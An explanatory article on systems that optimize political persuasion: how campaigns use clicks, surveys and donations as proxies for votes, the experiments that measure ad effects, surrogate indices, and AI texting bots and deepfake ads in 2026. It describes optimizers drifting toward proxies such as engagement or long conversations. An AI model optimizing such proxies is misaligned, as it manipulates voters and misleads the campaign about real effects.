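# Proxy signals in systems that optimize political persuasion, and how they drift from votes

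## What a persuasion optimizer is and why it needs substitute signals

A persuasion optimizer is a system that produces or selects messages, measures how people respond to them, and adjusts to raise a score meant to reflect persuasion. The messages can be video ads, emails, text messages or a chatbot's replies. Some optimizers are old and mostly human, such as a campaign office that tests a few slogans on a panel of voters and airs the best one. Others are software that reallocates an advertising budget every hour, or a language model trained to write whatever scores highest.

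A campaign wants such a system to win votes. But votes arrive only once, after all the messages have gone out, and the secret ballot hides how each person voted. So the system has to learn from substitute signals, such as clicks, donations or survey answers, and its usefulness depends on how closely those signals follow votes.

### The loop

Take a campaign that has 20 ads for one candidate and enough money to reach 100,000 people before election day. Its optimizer repeats five steps:

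1. Choose or generate a message. The software picks one of the 20 ads, or a language model writes a new one.
2. Deliver it to somebody, through a social media feed, a phone or a television.
3. Record a response: a click, a donation, an answer to a survey two days later, or nothing at all.
4. Turn the response into a score. Somebody on the staff has to decide here that a donation is worth, say, fifty clicks.
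5. Update, so that the next round favors messages like the ones that scored well.

The substitution happens in steps 3 and 4. After that, the score is the system's only information about what the campaign wants, so if the score is a poor guide to votes, nothing in step 5 will correct the error.

The simplest way to update is to pick the winner of a test. The campaign shows each ad to 1,000 people, compares the average scores and spends the rest of its money showing the top ad to the remaining 80,000. In much ordinary campaign work, people carry out roughly the same steps. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a report by an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, describes the polling, message testing and vetting that come before a campaign airs an expensive ad. In late October 2026 the Democratic group Tomorrow Together launched a $4 million ad campaign in four House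 districts and, as Curi reported in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (2026), based its line of attack on polls of those districts. The polls measured what voters already worried about and which party they trusted on it, but polls of existing opinion don't measure whether an ad about that worry would move anyone.

A fixed test spends as much on the worst ad as on the best. The usual remedy is a method called a multi-armed bandit, which shifts the budget while the campaign is still running. *Internet Advertising* (2012) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who must decide at every pull which one to play. Playing the machine that has paid best so far brings in money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. In the 20-ad example, the software would start with equal shares, cut back the ads that drew few clicks on the first day, and perhaps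 end the week with four ads getting nearly all the traffic.

Geng, Lin and Nair (2019), in *Online Evaluation of Audiences for Targeted Advertising via Bandit Experiments*, described a system of this kind on the advertising platform of the Chinese retailer JD.com. It learns which ad suits which audience, and in their experiments it was more efficient than fixed tests. *Comparison Lift* (2020) attributes the savings in a similar system to diverting traffic from ads that perform badly. Both systems advertise goods, but a political campaign could use the same method if it had responses that arrived while it still had money to reallocate. Votes arrive too late for this, so the campaign would need another signal.

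Developers can also use the score to train the language model that writes the ads, rather than only to choose among finished ads. The model writes a draft, the draft gets a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Meta has trained an ad-writing model this way on records of which ads drew clicks. A model trained this way can produce messages that nobody on the staff would have thought of, but the training requires scores for a very large number of drafts. No panel of voters can read that many, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give.

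More powerful methods need more feedback, but an election produces only one result. A fixed test can work with one round of results, a bandit needs a new round every day or every hour, and training needs at least thousands of scores.

### Why a high response is not an effect

The target outcome is what the operator wants to change, here votes cast for the candidate. A proxy is a quicker or more frequent signal that the operator uses in its place. The treatment effect of an ad is the difference it makes to a person's outcome, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome if the person sees the ad and Y(0) is the outcome if they don't. The average treatment effect is the average of this difference across people.

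Nobody can observe both terms of that subtraction for the same person. A randomized experiment, which companies call an A/B test, instead randomly assigns people to see the ad or not. The two groups are then alike on average, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the ad's effect.

Without a comparison group, a campaign can easily choose the wrong ad. Suppose it shows ad 7 to 1,000 of the candidate's followers, and 700 of them vote for her, but 698 would have done so anyway. It shows ad 12 to 1,000 undecided people, and 420 vote for her, of whom 400 would have done so anyway. Ad 7 gained two votes and ad 12 gained twenty. An optimizer that scored ads only by the behavior of the people they reached would still spend the campaign's money on ad 7, and would in effect be learning to find people who already support the candidate.

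Real campaigns have the same problem. *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* measures the effects of two sets of letters from Vote Forward, an organization that encourages people to vote by mailing them letters. Baseline turnout was 69% on its "Political" list and 33% on its "Social" list. The letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points on the Social list. The estimate for the Political list was 0.1 points, which is too small to interpret. The two sets of letters went to different people, so the comparison can't settle which wording was better, but it does show that the letters didn't have a larger measured effect on the list with higher turnout. As a rule of thumb, Vote Forward expects to measure smaller effects among people who are more likely to vote anyway.

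Assigning the 20 ads at random removes this error. If the campaign then counts clicks, it gets a sound estimate of each ad's effect on clicks, but it still doesn't know whether the ads change votes. And if every group sees an ad, the test can rank the ads but can't show whether any of them works better than no ad.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give an example of careful proxy measurement in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to that control, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters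 did. These are treatment effects on survey answers given right after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A later study instead measured real donations to Save the Children, which cost people something but, like the survey answers, are not votes. In that study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

### The signals a campaign can use

The signals differ in how soon and how often they arrive, and in who can see them. The delays below are typical for a US campaign.

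| Signal | Delay | Frequency | Who can observe it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Hours to weeks after polls close | Once per election | Everyone sees local totals; nobody sees a person's choice | Choices of candidate, added up over an area |
| Turnout records | Weeks to months after the election | Once per election | Anyone with access to the state's voter file | Whether a named person voted, not for whom |
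| Survey answers | Minutes to weeks | As often as the operator can pay | Whoever runs the survey | What people willing to answer say they think or intend |
| Donations | Minutes to days | Continuous, from few people | The campaign and its payment processor; larger gifts become public | Money, mostly from people already on side |
| Sign-ups | Minutes to days | Continuous | The campaign | Willingness to hear more or to help |
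| Clicks | Seconds | Continuous | The platform; the advertiser sees totals | Curiosity, interest, irritation or a slip of the thumb |
| Watch time | Seconds to minutes | Continuous | The platform; the advertiser sees totals | How long a video stayed on the screen |
| Replies | Seconds to days | Continuous | The campaign and its texting company | That a person wrote back, and what they wrote |
| Model predictions | Seconds | Unlimited | The operator | What a model expects people to do |

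Survey answers are the closest of the fast signals to political opinion, but they are expensive. For the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them, about one in 1,100, completed the first survey and enrolled. Participants received $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the last one, plus money for using the study's platform, and 81% answered at the end. They were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. A campaign could pay for this kind of feedback on a few messages, but hardly on the thousands of drafts needed to train a model.

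Campaigns can also predict voters' responses instead of measuring them, which costs less. In 2026, Republican strategists used Aaru, a company whose software creates pools of simulated voters from AI agents and polls them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that users found it much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling, and that it could also predict how voters might respond to a campaign ad. With this tool, the 20-ad campaign could score all its ads in an afternoon without showing any to real people. The assessment of its accuracy in Axios comes from strategists who use the product, which is weak evidence that it can replace voters.

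Signals from social media are free and plentiful, but they come from whoever is watching. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculated that the AI-made videos around Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles served mainly to spread among online influencers who already liked him. That can bring in followers and money from all over the country, but only people registered in Los Angeles could vote for him.

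### What campaigns ran in the 2026 midterms

Of the new tools, AI text conversations came closest to a persuasion optimizer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns that give a large language model approved material and let it text with voters. These agents can text with thousands of people a day. They keep a record of the issues that matter to voters, and some also try to persuade them. Ace Parsi, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI," used them in his campaign for Congress as a Democrat in West Virginia.

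In almost all cases, a human writes and sends the first text, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The AI takes over once the recipient answers. Convos, which sells the service, advises campaigns to keep the opening to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Another product, IONCandidate, answers in the candidate's voice, using the official platform, voting record and approved messaging, and passes sensitive exchanges to staff, according to Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*. North Dakota and California require the first message to disclose that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant.

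It is unclear how many campaigns took part, partly because clients prefer not to say. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached roughly half of its goal of more than 100 for the year. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a competitor, told Javaid that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people contacted exchange that many.

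The response was weaker in Wisconsin, where the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to support the liberal candidate Chris Taylor in the spring 2026 Supreme Court election. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 of them, about 1%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the reply count doesn't measure how much the texts contributed. To measure that, Defend Our Courts would have had to send no texts to a random part of its list and compare the two groups.

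Low reply rates also limit what a persuasive chatbot can do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps, since a voter has to receive a message before they can accept it. Suppose a conversation raises support for a candidate by five points among those who have it, and 1% of the people on the list have it. A campaign that texts 10,000 people then gains five votes. An optimizer that counts only what happens inside conversations will miss how few people have them, and one that rewards long conversations may just find people who enjoy arguing. Santalucia cited it as a point in the product's favor that some people talk to his firm's agent for hours. Subtext (2026), the texting company behind IONCandidate, promised buyers that they would not lose any "engagement or donation" because of a slow answer.

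These bots adapt to what a voter writes within a conversation, but the next voter gets the same model. Learning happens when responses change later messages, and by the companies' own accounts, people make most of those changes. Convos's co-founder told the Deseret News (2026) that it gives campaigns detailed information on voters' most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Campaigns can then change their messages accordingly. In California's June primary, canvassing operations similarly ran voter conversations through AI to sharpen their persuasion targeting, according to *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) by Higher Ground Labs, an investor in campaign technology for the left. These systems are persuasion optimizers that people update slowly, using someone's interpretation of what voters said as the score.

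The AI ads that drew the most attention in 2026 can be made without feedback. In the Texas Senate primary, Ken Paxton's campaign released a fabricated clip of his opponent John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn answered with an AI-generated video of Paxton. Software that only makes such videos is a content generator. It becomes part of an optimizer when a campaign measures how people respond and uses the results to decide what video to make next.

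After the election, Javaid reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid added that the data AI companies gathered during the cycle will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. For a texting company, that data is a large store of replies, with no record of how the people who wrote them voted.

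## How little election results can teach a learning system

A campaign that learned only from votes would learn very slowly, partly because the secret ballot hides how each person voted. Campaign messages also change few votes, and election results vary for so many other reasons that detecting the messages' effect takes an enormous number of voters or elections.

### What the public record contains

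The smallest area for which election offices publish vote totals is usually the precinct, whose residents share a polling place. A researcher who wants to measure real votes therefore has to assign messages to whole precincts or larger areas, as Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) point out in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* If a candidate gains 20 votes in a precinct where 300 people saw her ad, no one can tell from the total whether the ad won those votes. Some of her opponent's supporters may have stayed home, or some of her own may have moved in.

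Turnout is easier to study. US campaigns can use state voter files to look up who voted. British parties can buy copies of the register on which polling staff marked who voted. After an election, an optimizer can match these records to each person on its list and learn whether those who received a message were more likely to vote.

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), Aggarwal and colleagues used such records to evaluate an $8.9 million social media ad program that ran for eight months before the 2020 presidential election. The ads were meant to turn voters against Donald Trump and toward Joe Biden. The experiment covered 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states, and a random subset of these voters didn't get the ads.

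The program had no detectable effect on average turnout. Among people a statistical model had classed as leaning toward Biden, turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 0.2. Among Trump leaners, it fell by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3. If the ads had no effect, a gap of 0.7 points or more between the groups would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

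The ads were meant to change minds, but the turnout records could show only who voted. If a Trump leaner who was going to vote anyway switched to Biden, the records would show no effect. An optimizer trained on them would learn to mobilize people, and whether that helped its candidate would depend on a model's estimate of which side those people supported.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a campaign shows an ad to one random group of n people, shows nothing to another group of n, and somehow learns how all of them voted. If a share p of each group supports the candidate, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The true difference d then has to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus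 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.80² / d².

When support is near 50%, p(1 − p) is one quarter, and the formula becomes n ≈ 3.92/d².

| True effect on support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.3 points | 436,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. To compare each of its 20 ads with no ad, the campaign would need 21 groups, or about 820,000 people, to detect effects of one percentage point. The effects of two ads for the same candidate may differ by much less than that.

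The table also assumes that everyone's vote is known. A campaign would have to ask people how they voted, and most don't answer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* enrolled about one in 1,100 of the voters it emailed. At that rate, a single test with two groups of 39,000 would require emailing about 86 million people.

Precinct totals avoid the need for a survey, but neighbors tend to vote alike, so each additional voter in a precinct adds little information. If votes within a precinct have a correlation of 0.05, a precinct of 1,000 voters provides as much information as 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20, voters drawn from different places. Knowing how the precinct voted in the past recovers some of the lost information.

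The problem is worse when the unit is a whole election, as it is for a system that tries a strategy in one race and waits to see who wins. Suppose results vary by 5 points around the best available forecast, for reasons unconnected with the strategy. The same calculation gives 2 × 5² × 2.80² / 1², so detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 392 elections with the strategy and 392 without it. A party that fought 40 close House races every two years would need about 39 years to reach that total. By then the voters, the media and the party itself would have changed, so the result would describe conditions that no longer held.

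### What field experiments have found

An effect of 1 point would be large for a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election moved support by 0.13 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that a campaign's mail, calls, visits and ads persuade about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

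Most of these studies measured vote choice by survey, but the experiments that used precinct totals averaged −0.02 points, so the use of surveys doesn't seem to explain the result. A better reason for caution is that, judging by the published intervals, a single mail experiment supplies about 70% of the average's weight, and only two of the 29 estimates concern online ads. The evidence that late mail does little is therefore much stronger than the evidence about digital advertising.

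For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with an organization that sends canvassers to people's doors. It surveyed voters, randomly assigned them to a persuasive conversation or one on an unrelated topic, and surveyed them again. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where voters couldn't rely on party labels, the canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points.

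In Ohio in 2016, conversations in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points in a survey taken soon afterward. When the researchers surveyed the same people again near election day, they found no effect. An optimizer using the first survey would have scored the program as a great success and put more money into it.

This organization was a kind of persuasion optimizer run by people. In Ohio and North Carolina, it used early experiments to find the types of voter who seemed to respond, then sent its canvassers to them. Kalla and Broockman think this probably worked, but say the result could be a fluke. Only one of four estimates was distinguishable from zero, and the estimates come from comparing contacted and uncontacted voters over time, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. So even an organization that could afford large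 experiments in the middle of a campaign finished the campaign unsure what it had learned.

Few US experiments have measured the effect of digital ads on vote totals. Coppock and colleagues ran one in four Florida congressional districts in 2018. They randomly assigned 210 ZIP codes, 53 to each of two videos that attacked Republicans over gun control and 104 to no ads. The videos ran on Facebook and Instagram from October 25 until the $60,000 budget ran out, and drew more than 1.1 million views of at least three seconds.

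The researchers then compared the Democratic share of the vote in 853 precincts. They adjusted for how each precinct had voted in 2012, 2014 and 2016, which cut the standard error by more than half. The estimated effect was −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.6. That range is compatible both with ads that did nothing and with ads that added a point and a half, which many campaigns would buy for $60,000.

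The experiment had a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. To reach the usual 80%, it would have needed nearly six times as many similar ZIP codes. Coppock and colleagues therefore pooled their result with three earlier digital experiments, none of them statistically significant, and estimated an average effect of 0.7 points, give or take 0.4. Pooling can make small experiments informative, but only if somebody reports all of them. The result is also an average for digital ads in general, which doesn't show which of its own ads an optimizer should run.

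### Why "no detectable effect" can still decide a race

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the most precise test so far. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, including a comparison group who kept their political ads. For a second group on Facebook, the researchers removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of known supporters. Other ads replaced the removed ones, and participants didn't know the study was about advertising.

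Removing ads in this way measures the combined effect of everything the campaigns ran, which a test of one video cannot do. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarization or donations.

The 95% intervals rule out effects on turnout larger than 0.69 points, and effects on the margin between Trump and Biden larger than 2.7 points when all political ads were removed. (The paper prints these limits as 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points", but the researchers designed the study to detect turnout effects of about 1.5 points, so the figures must be fractions.) These limits are tight by the standards of academic research, but many close races are decided by less than 2.7 points.

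Gains for both parties could also partly cancel in the average across all users. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, so this would happen if each party gained votes among its own supporters. The 2025 working paper by Allcott and colleagues therefore estimates the ads' effect on net votes for the party whose supporters saw them. The estimate is 2.0 net votes per 100 people, counting a person who switches sides as two, with a standard error of 1.1 and a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 4.2.

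If a campaign showed such ads to 100,000 of its supporters, the interval would allow anything from a loss of about 200 net votes to a gain of 4,200. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. At 2 net votes per 100, ads shown to 600,000 of his supporters there would have covered that margin, but at a true effect of zero they would have added nothing. The experiment's results are consistent with both effects, even though it was larger than anything an ordinary campaign could run.

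The estimate is just as uncertain when expressed in votes per dollar. With the broader of two definitions of a presidential ad, the data rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000. Allcott and colleagues cite Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television. Facebook ads could therefore have produced no net votes, or five times as many per dollar as television. At the same spending per person, the experiment would have needed about 14 times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a return as small as television's.

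In the study by Allcott and colleagues, removing only the ads aimed with campaign data appeared to raise Trump's margin by 2.7 points. Taken alone, a result that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had tested nine main outcomes for each of three treatments, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for this. Removing all political ads, including these, had no such effect. The researchers concluded that the result was probably due to chance. An automated system that acted on every individually significant result would have shifted its budget toward ads aimed with campaign data.

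The study also measures the effect of ads that campaigns chose to run, most of which weren't mainly meant to persuade undecided people. Of the presidential ads that the Facebook comparison group saw, 46% were meant to raise money and 26% to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Ads designed and targeted to win votes might do better, but the messages in Kalla and Broockman's experiments were meant to persuade, and they also mostly failed when they came late in a general election.

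### What the 2026 midterms can establish about AI ads

Before the midterms, The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that strategists and experts thought AI-generated political ads appeared to be effective. After the vote, Javaid's report concluded in its headline that the ads "didn't sway voters." Both reports drew on strategists, whose impressions can't substitute for a comparison group.

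The public figures cover spending but not effects. In early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 ads that campaigns and groups had made or enhanced with AI, most of them favoring Republicans. Final spending was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads.

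That imbalance makes a simple comparison of results nearly useless. Nearly all the candidates who used AI ads were Republicans running in a midterm under a Republican president, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms. If they fell short of expectations, the ads might have failed, or they might have prevented a worse defeat. Comparing Republicans who used AI ads with Republicans who didn't removes the difference in party, but the two groups may still differ because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race.

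Opponents also responded. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico ran an ad in which he walked among televisions playing the AI-generated attacks on him and told viewers that he didn't need AI because the truth about Ken Paxton was bad enough. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reported that another of his ads carried the label "Made by humans, not AI." The Texas result therefore combines any effect of the attacks with any effect of the replies. An experiment that randomly withheld the attacks from some voters could have estimated their effect on the people who saw them, but both groups would still have been exposed to the same argument about AI.

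Even an ideal experiment with whole races could easily have missed small effects. If a coin flip had decided, in each of the 435 House districts, whether the Republican could use AI ads, and results had again varied by 5 points for unrelated reasons, the comparison would have had 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 points or more. Kalla and Broockman's average estimate for the effect of late campaign contact is a tenth of that.

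The 2026 results could have revealed the effect of AI ads if the ads had been worth ten points to everyone who ran them. But the results can't distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of half a point, which is the kind of advantage a persuasion optimizer would be used to find. That the ads "didn't sway voters" is a reasonable guess, because most late advertising has had little effect in experiments, but the evidence for it comes from those experiments, not from the election.

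The headline also doesn't address whether ads made with AI work better or worse than ads made by people. If the two work equally well, even if neither persuades anyone, the AI ad is the better choice for a campaign because it costs less than a filmed one. Election results would not help a campaign compare them either, because a race in which the candidate ran both kinds of ad still produces a single vote total.

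## When a short-term signal can stand in for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers have the same problem as campaigns. A trial may have to run for ten years to show whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, but a scan can show much sooner whether their tumors have shrunk. Statisticians have worked out conditions under which the quicker measure, called a surrogate, can replace the slower one. A campaign that scores its ads by clicks is using clicks as a surrogate for votes, so the same conditions apply.

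### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure that gives a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. In practice, this requires that once you know a person's value on the proxy, knowing which treatment they got tells you nothing more about their outcome. If W is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the outcome, then

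W ⊥ Y | S,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

Suppose a campaign tests a new ad against its current one. W is the ad a person saw, S is whether they clicked, and Y is whether they vote for the candidate. The criterion holds if clickers are equally likely to vote for her whichever ad they saw, and the same is true of non-clickers. It fails if the new ad persuades or annoys people who don't click on it. The criterion is hard to meet because hardly anyone clicks on ads.

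### Building a surrogate index

Several proxies together may come closer to meeting the criterion than any one of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data from the new experiment, which records treatments and proxies but not the outcome, and older data that includes both proxies and outcomes but need not include treatments. For the older data, a campaign could use a survey from the last election that asked people how they voted, matched to their clicks and donations.

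The calculation has four steps:

1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies S and background characteristics X, such as age and party. This prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
2. Run the new experiment and record the same proxies and characteristics.
3. Use the model to predict an outcome for each person in the experiment.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

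If the model is linear, the estimated effect on the long-term outcome is the sum of the treatment's effects on the proxies, each multiplied by that proxy's weight in the model. These weights come from data, so staff no longer have to decide how many clicks a donation is worth.

Suppose 90% of clickers in the older data support the candidate, compared with 50% of non-clickers. The model then counts each click as 0.4 votes. If the new ad raises the click rate from 1% to 2%, the index predicts a gain of 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percentage points of support.

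Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California. They set aside the long-term results of a randomized experiment with 5,445 people in Riverside, then tried to estimate those results from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early records predict later employment.

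The program raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The increase was 11.7 points in the first six quarters, so a forecast that assumed this early effect would last would have been nearly twice the actual effect. The index built from those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year average, but with only one quarter of data it gave 1.1. This was easier than predicting votes from clicks, because the first six quarters of employment are part of the nine-year average.

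### What the index assumes

The result of the calculation equals the treatment's effect on the outcome only under certain assumptions. One is that chance, or something the researchers have measured, determined who got the treatment. A campaign can satisfy this assumption by randomizing, but the others are harder to satisfy.

Full mediation is the assumption that an ad's whole effect on votes passes through the proxies. If a campaign records only clicks, this assumption fails when an ad changes a viewer's mind but the viewer scrolls on without clicking. Adding a survey question about the candidate would capture some of the missing effect.

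The index also requires that there be no confounding, meaning that nothing unmeasured influences both the proxies and the outcome. People who are already enthusiastic about a candidate are more likely to click and to vote for her, so clickers would vote for her more often even if clicking had no effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can make an index overestimate long-term effects even under full mediation. Full mediation without confounding implies Prentice's criterion.

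Finally, people with the same proxy values and characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in the new experiment as in the older data. Athey and colleagues call this comparability, and give the example of a model fitted to informative ads, which draw clicks from people interested in the product. A clickbait ad can draw as many clicks without interesting anyone in buying, and the model will still predict sales. They suggest adding the time people spend on the website as another proxy, which would probably reduce the error.

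No test can show that these assumptions are false if the two datasets are kept separate. If researchers know the outcomes of people in the experiment, they can check whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after accounting for the proxies. In the job-training data, the treatment still predicted the outcome when the proxies covered three or fewer calendar quarters, which is evidence that those proxies don't meet Prentice's criterion. A campaign could run this check on turnout, but for vote choice it would have to rely on surveys.

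### Why a good predictor of people can be a poor guide to ads

A campaign choosing ads needs to know whether the ads that raise clicks most also raise votes most. This correlation across ads can be very different from the correlation across people, which measures whether people who click are more likely to vote for the candidate.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of 12 randomized trials, with 11,955 patients, of drugs given before breast cancer surgery. Patients whose cancer disappeared after treatment had less than half the others' risk of relapse or death. Yet a treatment's effect on this early response barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. Across the trials, the early effects explained 3% of the variation in the later ones (95% interval, 0 to 25%).

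Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they get, and this alone can make the measures correlate strongly across patients. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively when some cancer remains, which can make up for a weaker first drug. A campaign does something similar if it sends canvassers to voters who ignored its ads. The canvassers may win over some of those voters, and the ad with fewer clicks will then look as good on election day as the ad with more.

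The relation between a treatment's effect on a short-term signal and its effect on a long-term outcome can also weaken over time. In 10 older trials for advanced colorectal cancer, effects on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that patients could get after their disease got worse.

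An operator can fit the weights of a proxy index to observed behavior or to the results of many past experiments. Using observed behavior is easier, but it mixes the effect of clicking with differences between people who click and people who don't. With experiments, the operator chooses weights so that each experiment's effects on the proxies predict its effect on the long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities broadly agreed that experiments are the better source when enough of them exist.

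In a campaign, short-term signals can rarely stand in for votes. Fitting an index of proxies from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments that measure the long-term outcome as the index has components. Coppock and colleagues pooled the digital ad experiments that had measured vote totals, and there were only four. An index with four weights can fit four experiments perfectly even if none of its proxies is related to votes.

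Small experiments add another error. If chance puts a few more of the candidate's supporters in the group that sees the new ad, that group will have more clicks and more votes, and the ad will seem to have raised both. Over many such tests, the estimated effects on clicks and votes will be correlated even if no ad did anything. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by randomly shuffling the treatment labels of past experiments. This makes all the true effects zero, but the two metrics will still appear related.

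Correlated measurement noise can make a proxy appear much more closely related to a long-term outcome than it is. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the outcome had a correlation of only 0.2. The noise in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The estimated effects therefore have an expected correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they require an estimate of how much of the correlation comes from noise.

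### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises a proxy that is positively related to the outcome, yet lowers the outcome. The table applies the earlier example to 10,000 people per ad. Its last three columns show the index's prediction for the new ad and two possible actual results.

| | Current ad | New ad, as predicted | New ad annoys non-clickers | New ad attracts existing supporters |
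|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickers | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Supporters among them | 90 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Non-clickers | 9,900 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Supporters among them | 4,950 | 4,900 | 4,851 | 4,860 |
| Total support | 50.40% | 50.80% | 50.31% | 50.40% |

If the new ad leaves non-clickers at 49.5% support instead of 50%, total support falls by 0.09 points. This is because the half-point loss applies to 98% of the audience, while the extra clicks come from 1%. An optimizer that measures only clicks would record the ad as a gain of 0.4 points.

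In the last column, the ad changes nobody's mind. It draws 100 more clicks, 90 of them from people who already supported the candidate. Those 90 move from one row of the table to another, so the number of supporters stays at 5,040 and the true effect is zero. Clickers are still 90% supporters, as in the older data, so a campaign that surveyed only its clickers would find nothing wrong.

More data of the same kind would make the campaign more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 people per ad, and treating the 90% and 50% as known, the index's estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.53, well above both zero and the true effect of −0.09. Even if the campaign could see everyone's vote, the standard error would be 0.7 points, far too large to detect the loss. Workshop participants similarly warned Sigerson and colleagues that intervals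 from indices fitted to observed behavior are often narrowest when the proxies explain little of the outcome, and that they leave out any error from confounding.

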